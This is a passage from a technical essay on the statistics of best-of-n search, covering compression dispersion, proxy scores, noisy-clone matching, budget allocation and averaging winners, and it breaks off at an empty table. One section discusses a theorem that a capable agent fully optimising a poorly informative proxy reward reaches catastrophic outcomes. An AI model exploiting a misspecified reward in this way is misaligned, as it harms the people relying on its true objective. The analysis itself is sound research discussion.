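The formulas predict the spread well. The target accounts for about four fifths of the variance, compared with a quarter when there is only one candidate. A larger pool makes the best distance more predictable, but not the best inner product. At alpha = 0.386, where delta falls to 0.5, the two contributions shrink to about 0.052 and 0.015.

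The equal-correlation model with ρ = 1/4 is much less accurate because it assumes normal tails and treats the target as a shift that affects every distance equally. It predicts an average of 0.89 and a standard deviation of 0.155.

The difference between 1.00 and 1.06 is a systematic error that comes mostly from leaving out the prefactor. Averaging 100 trials would reduce the random error to about 0.01 but leave this difference unchanged. The systematic error shrinks like (ln d)/d, faster than the target's contribution but more slowly than the candidates'. Kostina and Verdú describe the corresponding average overhead in compression as "dwarfed by its standard deviation". This is true in very high dimensions, but in this example the systematic error is still about 60 percent of the total standard deviation at 100 dimensions and about a third at 1,000.

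Reaching a given distance reliably also takes a much larger pool when the target is random. The pool of 210,000 contains a candidate within 1.08 of the target in nearly 60 percent of trials. For a fixed target of typical length, tripling the pool would raise the chance of success to about 95 percent. Random targets require about 80 times as many candidates, because the pool must be large enough for the difficult targets too.

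### The same split in lossy compression

Information theorists call the variability that comes from the target dispersion. In lossy compression, the target is the data, and the designer wants a codebook that represents it within a squared error of D per coordinate in all but a fraction ε of cases. In the notation used here, the required number of codewords satisfies

ln n = d R(D) + sqrt(d V) Q⁻¹(ε) + (1/2) ln d + O(1)

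where R(D) is the rate-distortion function, V is the dispersion, and Q⁻¹(ε) is the level that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ε. Kostina and Verdú and Ingber and Kochman (2011), in *The Dispersion of Lossy Source Coding*, independently derived the term with V. Tan (2026), in *Third-Order Asymptotics for Fixed-Length Lossy Compression of Discrete Memoryless Sources*, proved that the next term is (1/2) ln d for data with finitely many possible symbols, and describes matching bounds for Gaussian data.

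Ingber and Kochman show that the sqrt(d) term comes only from the chance that the data are too complex for the codebook to cover. Tan traces the logarithmic term to a prefactor of order sqrt(d) in the required number of codewords.

For Gaussian data with variance σ², Kostina and Verdú give the approximate number of nats needed to describe a particular t:

(d/2) ln(σ²/D) + (1/2)(|t|²/σ² − d)

The first part is d R(D). The second part depends only on the target's length and has variance d/2, so V = 1/2 for any permitted error.

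Suppose d = 100, D = σ²/2, and the code may fail 5 percent of the time. The main term is 34.7 nats. Allowing for variation in the data adds 11.6 nats, which multiplies the required number of codewords by about 110,000. The logarithmic term adds 2.3 nats, which multiplies the number of codewords by another factor of ten.

When the number of codewords is fixed instead, the error varies. For Gaussian data in d dimensions, Kostina and Verdú find that its standard deviation is about sqrt(2/d) times the limiting error, or 14 percent of it when d is 100. Keeping the error within 10 percent of the limit in 95 percent of cases requires blocks of about 540 coordinates.

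Better codewords cannot remove this variation, because Ingber and Kochman's lower bound applies to every codebook, including carefully arranged ones. For Gaussian data, the codebook must cover a ball large enough to contain the data with probability 1 − ε, and the radius of that ball depends on how much the data's length varies.

Variation at this scale disappears only in special cases. In *Critical Behavior in Lossy Source Coding*, Dembo and Kontoyiannis show that when variable-length codes keep the error below a fixed limit, the description length always varies by order sqrt(d) unless the data are discrete and uniformly distributed. Fair coin flips are the simplest exception, which agrees with the independence of plus-or-minus-one matches.

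Heavier-tailed data increase the dispersion. For codebooks designed for Gaussian data, *Refined Asymptotics for Rate-Distortion using Gaussian Codebooks for Arbitrary Sources* gives

V = Var(X²) / (4 E[X²]²)

where X is one coordinate of the data. The value is 1/2 for normal coordinates, 5/4 for coordinates with a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails on both sides, and zero if every coordinate is plus or minus one. The formula is the same whether the codewords have independent normal coordinates or lie on a sphere, because nearly all failures come from unusual data.

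### Estimating the target's effect before the search

After drawing a target, a searcher can estimate the target's effect from a small pilot sample before running the full search. The squared distance to a random candidate averages d + |t|², so subtracting d from the pilot's average estimates |t|². For a target of typical length, the squared distance to one candidate has a standard deviation of about sqrt(6d), so the average over three candidates has a standard deviation of about sqrt(2d). This equals the standard deviation of |t|² across random targets, so a three-candidate pilot estimates |t|² about as accurately as knowing only the distribution of targets.

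In the worked example, a pilot of 30 candidates reduces the forecast's uncertainty about the target from 0.091 to about 0.029. The forecast's total standard deviation falls from 0.101 to about 0.052, and most of what remains comes from the candidates still to be drawn.

With inner products, the target's length affects the spread of the scores but not their mean, so the pilot's average can't be used to estimate that length. The root mean square of m pilot scores estimates the length |t| with a relative error of about 1/sqrt(2m). A searcher who knows the distribution of targets can already guess the mean length, with a relative error of about 1/sqrt(2d). The pilot therefore needs about d candidates, instead of three, to be as accurate.

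## Allowing for a score that measures the target imperfectly

The forecasts so far assume that the searcher can measure each candidate's true score. Many searches rank candidates by a proxy score instead, such as a reward model's rating, a quick test, or a comparison with a blurred copy of the target. The candidate with the highest proxy score may not have the highest true score.

### The factor r

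Let S_i be a candidate's true score and P_i its proxy score, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose that the pairs are independent across candidates, and that the two scores in each pair are jointly Gaussian with correlation r. Then

S_i = r P_i + sqrt(1 − r²) e_i

where e_i is a standard normal variable independent of all the proxy scores. The choice of winner depends only on the proxy scores, so the winner's e_i still has mean 0. The winner's proxy score is M_n, the largest of n independent standard normal variables. Therefore

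E(winner's true score) = r E(M_n)

With an imperfect score, the expected gain is a fraction r of E(M_n), the expected gain with a perfect score. This result is exact, and the fraction is the same for every n.

The winner's true score is r M_n plus an independent normal variable with variance 1 − r². The best score in a pool with a common factor has the same distribution when the correlation between candidates is 1 − r², so the earlier table for correlated candidates applies here too. With r = 0.5, selecting from 1,000 candidates does only about as well as selecting from 12 perfectly scored ones.

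The winner's proxy score also overstates its quality. If the proxy is the true score plus independent noise, the winner's expected true gain is r² times its gain in proxy score. When the noise has the same variance as the true score, r is 0.71. The searcher can then expect 71 percent of the gain from selecting by the true score, but only half of the winner's gain in proxy score.

Improving the score can help more than enlarging the pool. With 1,000 candidates, raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the expected true score as much as drawing about 12 times as many candidates.

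### A test on generated videos

*CachedSearch* (Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) states the same result and tests it on a text-to-video model. A full video takes about 68 seconds to generate, while a rough draft that reuses earlier computations takes about 35. The method drafts every candidate, scores the drafts with a reward model, and generates only the winner in full, from the same random seed. The draft's score is the proxy, and the full video's score from the same reward model counts as the true score.

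To estimate r, they use the rank correlation ρ_s between the two sets of scores, because stretching the proxy's scale does not change which candidate wins. For jointly Gaussian scores,

r = 2 sin(π ρ_s / 6)

The median rank correlation over 50 prompts was 0.905, which gives an r of about 0.913. A rank correlation computed from a few candidates tends to be too low, so the analysis also corrected for this and applied the model to each prompt's actual scores. The table compares the predicted and measured shares of the gain from scoring full videos.

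| Candidates | Predicted share of the gain | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.3% | 91.1% |
| 4 | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| 8 | 90.0% | 92.2% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 95.7% |

The prediction is accurate up to eight candidates and too low at 16. The gap at 16 is about 1.5 standard deviations of the model's sampling noise, so chance could explain much of it. Saini and colleagues also find that the drafts mostly misrank candidates in the middle of the ranking. With 16 candidates, the chosen one was among the true top two for 92 percent of prompts, compared with 86 percent in the Gaussian model.

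The share could also rise with n if the true score has a maximum. As the pool grows, the true scores of the chosen candidate and the best one both approach that maximum, so the share approaches 1. But for the scores in this experiment, this effect raises the share by less than one percentage point between two candidates and 16.

Choosing the wrong candidate often loses little of the gain. In the main experiment with eight candidates, the draft and full scores gave the same winner for only 64 percent of prompts, but selecting by draft score kept 94.7 percent of the total gain. The winners differed more often when a prompt's candidates had similar scores. Prompts with widely spread scores count more toward the total gain, and the draft scores ranked their candidates more accurately.

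The factor r also gives a rough prediction when the two scores come from different judges. On 467 prompts, the reward model used for selection, ImageReward, had a median rank correlation of 0.24 with a second judge, VideoScore. The formula converts this to r = 0.25, and selecting full videos with ImageReward captured 21 percent of the gain available under VideoScore. Using drafts lowered this to 19 percent, so the choice of judge mattered far more than the quality of the drafts.

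### Searching with a noisy copy of the target

Suppose the scorer has only a noisy copy of the target, and let c be the cosine of the angle between the two. The candidates are random directions, and the winner is the one with the largest overlap, q, with the copy.

As before, selection leaves the winner random in every direction perpendicular to the vector used for scoring, which is now the copy. On average, the perpendicular part adds nothing to the overlap with the real target. The part along the copy adds cq, so

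E(overlap with the target) = c E(q)

This is exact in every dimension and for every pool size. As the pool grows, q approaches 1 and the selected candidate approaches the copy's direction, so its expected overlap with the target approaches c, the copy's own overlap.

For example, if the copy adds noise as large as the target in every coordinate, c is about 0.71 in high dimensions. In 100 dimensions, the best of a million random directions then has an expected overlap of about 0.46 with the copy and 0.33 with the target. In the exponential regime, the overlap with the target tends to c sqrt(1 − exp(−2 alpha)), which at alpha = 1 is 93 percent of its maximum of c.

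An unlimited search with the noisy copy reaches an overlap of at most 0.71 with the target. A search with a perfect score can match that by finding one candidate with at least that overlap. In ten dimensions, about one random direction in 134 qualifies. In 100 dimensions, only about one in 10^16 does, so in practice this ceiling matters most when the dimension is low.

For Gaussian candidates scored by inner product, the correlation r between the true and proxy scores is exactly c. The expected true score has no ceiling, because a larger pool contains candidates that extend further along the copy. The direction of these candidates still approaches the copy's, so the overlap has the same ceiling as before.

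### Two accurate comparisons against an unlimited noisy search

Liang uses the house hunt as one half of a comparison between accurate and noisy search. In the main version, a person called the Subject is looking for a partner. The Subject replaces the ideal house at the centre of the ball, other people replace the houses, and the attributes describe personality.

The Subject can meet m people, judge each distance accurately and choose the closest person, or use a platform that compares AI "clones", which are noisy copies of people's attributes. For each comparison, the platform adds independent Gaussian noise with variance τ² to every coordinate of both clones. It recommends the person whose clone is closest to the Subject's, but the Subject's payoff depends on the real distance.

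Liang proves that some finite number of meetings always beats the platform, however many people the platform searches. With one attribute and τ = 0.05, 17 meetings are enough. The main theorem is that two meetings beat a platform of any size when the number of attributes d is large enough.

The proof starts with the platform's best possible result, a person whose clone coincides with the Subject's. Liang shows that closer clones imply a smaller expected distance between the people, so no finite platform can do better. If the clones coincide, the noise must exactly cancel the real difference between the two people. The match therefore has the same distribution as the noise, restricted to the ball. Its density at distance s from the centre is proportional to

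s^(d−1) exp(−s²/(4τ²))

The first factor reflects how much of the ball lies at distance s, and the second reflects what the platform has learned. As d grows, the first factor makes the match more likely to lie near the surface of the ball, where the second factor is almost constant, so the recommended person differs little from a random one.

A random person is at an expected distance of d/(d + 1), so all three options approach 1 as d grows. The theorem depends on how fast they do so:

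- Choosing the better of two people reduces the expected distance by d/((2d + 1)(d + 1)), or about 1/(2d).
- Using an unlimited platform reduces it by an amount that shrinks faster than 1/d. Expanding the density near the surface gives about 1/(2τ²d²).

If the expansion includes the next terms, the two options are equally good at about d = 3/(2τ²). This estimate is most accurate when τ is small.

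Liang also simulated a platform with 10,000 people, averaging over 1,000 trials. The table gives some of the average distances from the April 2025 version of the paper, along with the exact value for one random person.

| Attributes | Better of two meetings | Platform with 10,000 people | One random person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.335 | 0.055 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.868 | 0.366 | 0.909 |
| 50 | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.980 |
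| 100 | 0.9849 | 0.9818 | 0.9901 |
| 150 | 0.9902 | 0.9903 | 0.9934 |
| 1,000 | 0.9985 | 0.9990 | 0.9990 |

The two meetings start to do better than the platform at about 150 attributes. At that point neither option helps much, since each brings the Subject only about 0.003 closer than a random choice would.

The paper gives the noise variance in this simulation as 0.05, but the results fit a standard deviation of 0.05, or a variance of 0.0025. With one attribute and a variance of 0.05, even a platform with unlimited people would leave an average distance of 0.25, far above the simulated 0.055. At that variance, 25 attributes would be enough for two meetings to beat a platform of any size. With a standard deviation of 0.05, that takes about 600 attributes, though 150 are enough to beat a platform of 10,000 people.

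The abstract of Liang's January 2026 revision keeps both main conclusions, that a finite number of meetings beats an unlimited platform and that two meetings are enough when the dimension is high.

### What the two-meeting theorem depends on

In the theorem, the noise in each coordinate stays fixed as d grows, but the coordinates shrink because a point in the unit ball has length at most 1. Each coordinate has variance 1/(d + 2), while the noise in the difference between two clones has variance 2τ². With τ = 0.05, the signal-to-noise ratio falls from 67 with one attribute to 1.3 with 150 and 0.2 with 1,000. The correlation between the true and measured squared distances falls from 0.73 with ten attributes to 0.08 with 150. Adding attributes therefore makes the measurements worse as well as the search harder.

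Suppose instead that the noise shrinks as attributes are added, so that its total size stays fixed. Let b = 2τ²d be the mean squared length of the noise in one comparison. For large d, the density above gives three possible results for an unlimited platform:

- If b is above 3, two accurate meetings still beat the platform.
- If b is between 1 and 3, a larger but fixed number of meetings is enough. It is the smallest m for which 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m exceeds b/(b − 1). For b = 2, this is four meetings, and for b = 1.5 it is about 11.
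- If b is below 1, the platform's match settles at a distance of sqrt(b), while the best of any fixed number of meetings approaches a distance of 1. The number of meetings needed to match the platform grows like b^(−d/2). For b = 0.5 and 100 attributes, it is about 10^15.

Small enough total noise therefore reverses the theorem's conclusion. But the unlimited platform needs an exponentially large population to achieve these results. With b = 0.5, a platform of 10,000 people still does worse than two meetings when there are more than about 200 attributes.

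This happens because the Subject is at the centre of the ball, so nearly everyone is almost equally far away. Their squared distances vary by only about 2/d, while the measurement errors vary by much more, on the order of 1/sqrt(d). For a platform of fixed size to keep its advantage, the noise in each coordinate would have to shrink like 1/d.

Liang puts the Subject at the centre to make the model tractable. If the Subject were near the surface instead, the true squared distances would also vary by order 1/sqrt(d), because some people would lie more in the Subject's direction than others. With b = 0.5, the correlation between true and measured squared distances would then stay near 0.69 as d grows. With the factor r applied, choosing from a platform of 10,000 people would work about as well as choosing from 150 accurate meetings.

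The theorem is therefore strong evidence against noisy search only when errors accumulate with each added attribute. Liang notes that the theorem's practical relevance also depends on whether a match requires many attributes that cannot be predicted from a few others. For any fixed number of attributes, the expected distance on a platform with unlimited candidates approaches zero as the noise approaches zero. Reducing the noise can therefore keep improving the match after adding candidates no longer helps.

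Accuracy also affects who gets chosen. Liang considers two equally large groups with the same distribution of attributes, one of which has more accurate clones. On a very large platform, the match is more likely to come from that group, with a probability that approaches 1 as d grows. With 100 attributes and noise variances of 0.05 and 0.055, the probability is already about 90 percent. Noise tends to increase the measured distance, which puts people with less accurate clones at a disadvantage. With an inner-product score, noise instead spreads out the proxy scores, so less accurately measured candidates win more often.

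### When stronger selection does harm

With jointly Gaussian scores and a positive r, the winner is better on average than a random candidate, however large the pool, because a candidate with proxy score P has an expected true score of rP, however high P is. Selection can do harm only if this relationship changes at high proxy scores.

Even a rare flaw in the proxy can break its straight-line relationship with the true score. Suppose r = 0.5, except that one candidate in a million has a proxy score of 10 and a true score of −10. In a pool of 1,000, the flaw hardly affects the expected result, and a pilot sample of that size would almost certainly miss it. In a pool of ten million, the selected candidate almost always has a true score of −10. Heavy-tailed or uneven errors in reward models can also break this relationship.

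*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) drops the assumption that true and proxy scores are jointly Gaussian. In its model, a designer fixes a proxy reward, and a highly capable agent learns how its environment works, then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The true and proxy rewards both depend only on the outcome, not on the actions that led to it.

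The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The first, V_0, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or the true reward. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over. The second, V_u, is the best expected true reward when a capable agent optimises a reward function unrelated to the true one. Let s_u be the standard deviation of the true reward in that case. Performance is catastrophic if the expected true reward is below a chosen safety threshold V_s, which lies between V_u + s_u/2 and V_0.

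The theorem assumes that:

- the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, have the same distribution, and lie between −1 and 1
- these rewards are independent of the set of outcome distributions that the agent can bring about
- once the true reward is known, the proxy reward gives no further information about the environment
- V_u is not negative.

The second assumption is about which outcomes are possible and doesn't specify which policy leads to each one. Ordinary behaviour can therefore still lead to good outcomes, even if most outcomes a capable agent could reach are bad.

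Let p be the probability with which a capable agent can bring about a chosen outcome, averaged over environments, for the outcome where this average is highest. Marklund and colleagues prove that the agent can avoid catastrophe only if the proxy reward contains at least

K / p

bits of information about the true reward. Here K is the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, from a coin that lands heads with probability V_s to one that does so with probability V_u + s_u/2. If the proxy contains less information, optimising it fully leads to catastrophe. The factor 1/p arises because any one safe outcome may turn out to be unreachable, so the proxy must identify many alternatives.

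With V_s = 0.5, V_u + s_u/2 = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is a small amount of data by modern standards. The bound grows in proportion to 1/p but only logarithmically as V_u + s_u/2 shrinks, so it is prohibitive mainly when p is extremely small.

Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirements would be prohibitive in practice, and give the example of a coding agent that manages an energy grid. They suggest that describing one outcome could take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But with V_s = 0.5, K would reach terabytes only if V_u + s_u/2 had trillions of zeros right after the decimal point. The example therefore relies on much stronger assumptions than the theorem does.

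The assumption that rewards are independent across outcomes is also strong, because it means the agent can't learn about one outcome's reward from another's. A second theorem relaxes it by sorting outcomes into groups, where rewards are equal within a group and independent between groups. The bound has the same form, but p becomes the probability of reaching a group. If reaching some outcome in a group is much easier than reaching any particular one, the designer needs to supply much less information.

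Limited optimisation can still help. Marklund and colleagues penalise an agent for moving away from the best uninformed policies. If those policies sometimes differ in their true performance, then for any positive information limit, some combination of proxy reward and penalty strength achieves more than V_0. The theorem does not give a method for finding either one.

The catastrophe result also requires the designer to fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues expect that updating the objective during use would reduce the information needed at the start. They leave open the question of when trained systems with frozen weights are safe, since these do not explicitly optimise a reward after deployment.

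## Deciding how many candidates to draw, or whether to search differently

A searcher with a limited budget can use it to draw more candidates, score candidates more accurately, or search in a different way. A small pilot sample provides most of the information needed to choose.

### From a pilot to a decision

1. From several pilot batches, estimate the correlation between candidates and the spread of scores within a batch.
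2. Measure each pilot candidate twice. If the two measurements have independent errors, their correlation within a batch estimates r², where r is the correlation between the measured and true scores. Multiply the within-batch standard deviation of single measurements by r to get σ_w, the standard deviation of the true scores.
3. Compute the gain from doubling the pool, r σ_w ln 2 / sqrt(2 ln n).
4. Compare this gain with the cost of n more candidates, and with what the same money would achieve elsewhere.

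Suppose σ_w is 6 points, r is 0.8 and the pool has 1,000 candidates. Doubling the pool adds about 0.9 points. Raising r to 0.9 adds about 1.9 points, slightly more than quadrupling the pool would. Raising r is therefore the better choice if it takes fewer resources than drawing 3,000 more candidates.

Estimating r within batches matters because differences between batches can make a score look more accurate than it is. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from software repair. A verifier, which judges candidate answers, ranked a correct fix above a wrong one 79 percent of the time when the comparison mixed tasks, but only 75 percent within a task.

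The forecast only has to rank the options correctly, so errors that affect every option equally don't change the choice. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, uses a labelled pilot to divide a budget between candidates, models and checks. On a set of maths problems with a simulated verifier, its largest forecast error averaged 11.1 percentage points, but the allocations it chose were only 0.54 points worse than the best. Assuming that errors were independent raised this loss to 1.69 points.

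A searcher who sees each score before drawing again need not fix the number of draws in advance. If the score distribution is known, the best rule is to stop at the first score above a threshold. The threshold is the score at which the expected improvement from one more draw equals the smallest improvement that would justify drawing. If scores are normal and that smallest improvement is 0.001 standard deviations, the threshold is 2.72 standard deviations above the mean. The rule then takes about 300 draws on average and gives an expected best score of 3.02 standard deviations above the mean. A searcher who fixes the number of draws in advance needs about 470 to match that, because they keep drawing after an early success.

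*Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) adapts this rule to an unknown distribution by learning the threshold during the search. The method matched best-of-n on language models while generating 15 to 35 percent fewer answers on average.

### More candidates or more careful scoring

Suppose the budget allows 1,000 measurements, and the measurement noise has twice the spread of the true scores. Averaging k measurements of a candidate divides the noise variance by k, so

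r = 1 / sqrt(1 + 4/k)

The table gives the winner's expected true score, in standard deviations of the true scores.

| Candidates | Measurements of each | r | Winner's expected true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.45 | 1.45 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.58 | 1.75 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.75 | 2.05 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.85 | 2.12 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.91 | 2.05 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.96 | 1.80 |

Measuring 100 candidates ten times each works much better than measuring 1,000 once each, but with the same budget, anything from five to 20 measurements per candidate works almost as well as ten. In this example, the ratio of the noise variance to the variance of the true scores is 4. The best number of measurements per candidate is about 2.5 times this ratio if that lets the budget cover about 100 candidates, and about 4.5 times if it covers about 1,000. If the noise has only half the spread of the true scores, measuring each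 candidate once is best.

Measuring candidates repeatedly becomes more attractive when each candidate also has its own cost. *Resource Allocation for Maximizing Prediction Accuracy and Genetic Gain of Genomic Selection* simulated plant breeding with a budget equal to the cost of 250 field measurements. When genotyping a plant line cost half as much as a field measurement, testing 167 lines once and testing 100 lines twice gave equal gains. When the two costs were equal, testing 62 lines three times gave the largest gain.

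Measuring in stages works better still. If the searcher measures 500 candidates once, then measures the top 50 ten more times each, the winner's expected true score rises to about 2.5. Breeders have long selected in stages. In a livestock simulation with 14,000 progeny available for testing, *A Strategy To Exploit Surrogate Sire Technology in Livestock Breeding Programs* found that it was best to test 112 candidates, with 125 progeny each.

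Successive halving extends this to many stages by repeatedly discarding the worse half of the candidates and measuring the rest more often. In *Pure-Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits with General Arm Reservoirs* (2018), starting with as many candidates as the budget allowed did at least as well as starting with fewer. A budget of 1,000 measurements allows about 140 candidates, because the later stages need most of the measurements.

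All these calculations assume that repeated measurements have independent errors. If half the noise variance comes from an error that recurs every time a candidate is measured, r cannot exceed 0.58. Measuring 100 candidates ten times each then gives 1.40, less than the 1.45 from measuring 1,000 candidates once each.

Iyengar found both situations when using language models as judges. On GPQA, which consists of difficult science questions, taking a majority vote of nine judgements instead of using one raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, the extra judgements made almost no difference. At least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers there, so asking again mostly repeated the mistake.

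### How AI agents split such a budget

Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, tested how five language models divide measurements between new candidates and repeats. Each model ran a simulated protein experiment with 60 measurements and noise equal to 7.3 percent of the true value. It then chose one candidate, and that candidate's true value was its result. The models saw their full history each round but had no tools.

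The table gives the results on an artificial landscape, where the starting candidate had a value of 6.87 and the best possible candidate 8.76. It also includes two scripted rules, one that tries variants of its best candidate and one that fits a simple model to its measurements to choose new candidates.

| Searcher | Measurements spent on repeats | True value of final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 |
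| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 |
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 |
| Rule that tries variants | 24% | 7.87 |
| Rule that fits a model | 38% | 7.93 |

Every language model did worse than both rules, although the rule that tries variants had an advantage because Karim and Keon chose its number of repeats after seeing which number worked best. The three models that repeated measurements most chose well among the candidates they had measured, but they measured too few good ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the rule that tries variants, but often chose a candidate because of one lucky measurement.

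The models that repeated candidates too often seemed to have trouble generating new ones. On data from a real protein, GB1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates. When Karim and Keon gave them a list of untried candidates, the value of their final choices rose by more than three units. On the artificial landscape, a summary of past measurements hardly changed how often the models repeated candidates.

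The right share of measurements to use for repeats depends on the problem. On the artificial landscape, the ten best candidates were within 0.32 noise standard deviations of the top, so a single measurement could easily misrank them. On GB1, the ten best were spread over 2.95 noise standard deviations, and the best scripted rule used less than 1 percent of its measurements for repeats.

### Averaging several winners

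Keeping only the winner discards information from the other high-scoring candidates. If candidates are vectors that the searcher can combine, the average of the best m can be far closer to the target than any one of those m candidates.

In cryo-electron microscopy, for example, researchers average many very noisy images of frozen molecules to make the structure visible. If they select images that resemble a reference picture, the average can look like the reference even when every image is pure noise. This is called "Einstein from noise", after a demonstration that rotated and shifted noise images to match a photograph of Albert Einstein. *Structure from Noise* (2025) distinguishes such alignment from selection, which is the mechanism relevant to best-of-n.

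To see how selection produces the effect, treat each image as a random direction in p dimensions. The best m of n images have a typical overlap with the reference of about q = sqrt(2 ln(n/m)/p). Averaging preserves this shared component. The perpendicular components point in unrelated directions, so their average has a length of only about 1/sqrt(m). The overlap of the average with the reference is therefore

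q / sqrt(q² + 1/m) = sqrt(2g / (1 + 2g)), where g = (m/p) ln(n/m)

In *Quantification of model bias underlying the phenomenon of “Einstein from noise”*, Wang, Yao and colleagues prove this approximation for large n, p and m when (ln n)²/p and m/n are both small. They simulated two million noise images of 120 by 120 pixels (p = 14,400). The best single image had an overlap of only 0.039 with Einstein's face, but the average of the best 800 had an overlap of 0.650 and was a recognisable portrait.

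For these numbers, g is 0.435 and the formula gives 0.68. A more accurate version replaces 2g with

(m/p) (2 ln(n/m) − ln ln(n/m) − ln 4π + 2)

and gives 0.648. To find a single image with an overlap of even 0.15 would take more than 10^70 images.

Averaging more images increases the overlap until the weaker ones start to lower it. For normal scores, the best share to keep is about 27 percent, which in this example gives an overlap of 0.99. That share is too large for the formula with g, which requires m/n to be small.

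This overlap is a bias for microscopists, because the reference may be wrong, but it is progress for a searcher who wants to recover the reference. If the scorer has only a noisy copy of the target, however, the average approaches the copy. In *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*, Yin and Ling (2026) find a similar limit when images are aligned to a template, where more observations make the false structure more stable without removing it.

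Averaging the best candidates can also help when the score is squared distance to a hidden point. Meunier, Chevaleyre and colleagues (2020), in *On averaging the best samples in evolutionary computation*, draw n points uniformly from a ball containing the hidden point. For a fixed dimension d, the squared error of the best single point shrinks like n^(−2/d), while that of the average of a suitable fraction of the best points shrinks like 1/n.

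Suppose the ball has radius 1 and five dimensions, and the hidden point lies a third of the way from the centre to the surface. With 10,000 draws, the best point has an expected squared error of about 0.022. The paper's formula gives an expected squared error of about 0.0003 for the average of the best 1,000.

The averaged points must surround the target evenly, which limits the share worth keeping to about (1 − e)^d, where e is the target's distance from the centre as a fraction of the radius. The limit is 13 percent in this example, but it would be less than two in a billion in 50 dimensions. Averaging also works less well when the score has many peaks, because the average of points near different peaks may lie in a valley. *Asymptotic convergence rates for averaging strategies* (2021) found that, as the dimension rose, averaging needed very large samples to beat random search on such a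 function.

### Scoring parts separately

If the total score is a sum over B blocks of coordinates, the searcher can draw m candidates, choose the best version of each block among them, and combine these blocks. This finds the best of m^B combinations after scoring only mB blocks. If the blocks have equal variance, the expected gain is sqrt(B) times the gain from choosing the best whole candidate.

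With ten candidates and ten blocks, the expected score rises from 1.54 to 4.87 standard deviations, about the same as the best of a million independent candidates. The ten billion possible combinations share blocks, so their best score is lower than that of ten billion independent candidates, although the two scores are equal to leading order in ln m.

In *Selecting Chromosomes for Polygenic Traits*, Zuk applies this idea to assembling a genome from the chromosomes of several source strains. For yeast, which has 16 chromosomes of unequal length, he predicts 3.89 times the gain from choosing a whole genome, close to the 4 times expected with equal blocks. His simulations, which used a nonlinear measure of success, gave a ratio of about 3. He warns that interactions between chromosomes could reduce the gain. Choosing blocks to bring the total close to a set value, instead of maximising it,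 is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

When the score is additive, a searcher does not need to see separate block scores. They can change one block at a time and attribute each change in the total to that block.

Feedback on unfinished candidates can also make a search much shorter. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers a generator that must produce a string of D zeros by drawing random bits. If a verifier checks only complete strings, the generator must draw an average of 2^D · D bits. If the verifier checks each bit as it is drawn, the average falls to 2D. For a 20-bit string, this reduces the average from about 21 million draws to 40. The calculation assumes that the verifier always correctly detects whether an unfinished string can still succeed.

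The benefit is smaller in language models. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025), choosing among four continuations every 16 tokens gave a higher worst-case reward than choosing among 16 complete answers.

### Repeated rounds and gradients

A searcher can also build on the winner of each round. Suppose that each round adds several random steps to the current vector, one at a time, and keeps the one with the best score. If the score is an inner product with the target, R rounds of n steps in d dimensions lead to an overlap of about

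sqrt(R e² / (R e² + d))

where e is the expected maximum of n standard normal variables. For a fixed number of evaluations, the best choice is five steps per round.

The table compares ways to use 1,000 exact scores in 1,000 dimensions.

| Method | Overlap with the target |
|---|---|
| Keep the best of 1,000 candidates | 0.10 |
| Run 200 rounds of five | 0.46 |
| Average the best 270 candidates | 0.54 |
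| Average all 1,000, weighted by their scores | 0.71 |
| Solve for the target from the 1,000 scores | 1.00 |

A single pool would need about 10^53 candidates to match the 200 rounds. The last method works because each score gives a linear equation in the target's coordinates, so 1,000 independent equations determine the target exactly. If the scores are noisy, this solution can be very inaccurate, and the weighted average is safer.

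The gradient provides the same information directly, by giving the slope of the score in every coordinate. When the score is an inner product with the target, the gradient is the target itself. A searcher who can only measure scores can estimate the gradient with d + 1 evaluations by changing one coordinate at a time. In ten dimensions this takes 11 evaluations, compared with 8.9 million random points in Polyak and Shcherbakov's example.

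But following a gradient only works if the local slope leads towards a good solution. Polyak and Shcherbakov construct a function on a ball that slopes towards a mediocre optimum almost everywhere, while the true optimum lies in a thin cap on the opposite side. In 15 dimensions, a random point falls in the cap with a probability of about 10^−15. On this function, standard search methods that start from random points do no better than random sampling.

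When the score has several peaks, a searcher can combine the approaches by running several searches and keeping the best result, so that each run is one candidate. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) compared ways to divide a fixed number of rounds among independent runs. Runs of 10 to 20 rounds matched the best allocation found in hindsight. Single-round sampling did worse because it never improved its first attempts, and runs of 30 rounds did worse because they made most of their progress early. Restarts still mattered, since only one of 52 runs found the best solution.

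In David MacKay's 1999 model of evolution, a population with a genome of G bits gains up to about one bit of information per generation through mutation alone, but about sqrt(G) bits when parents' genes recombine. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022) objects that the model's assumption of strictly additive fitness is too unrealistic for any living organism. The assumption matters because combining good parts works best when each part's value does not depend on the others.

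### Signs that a forecast is wrong

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
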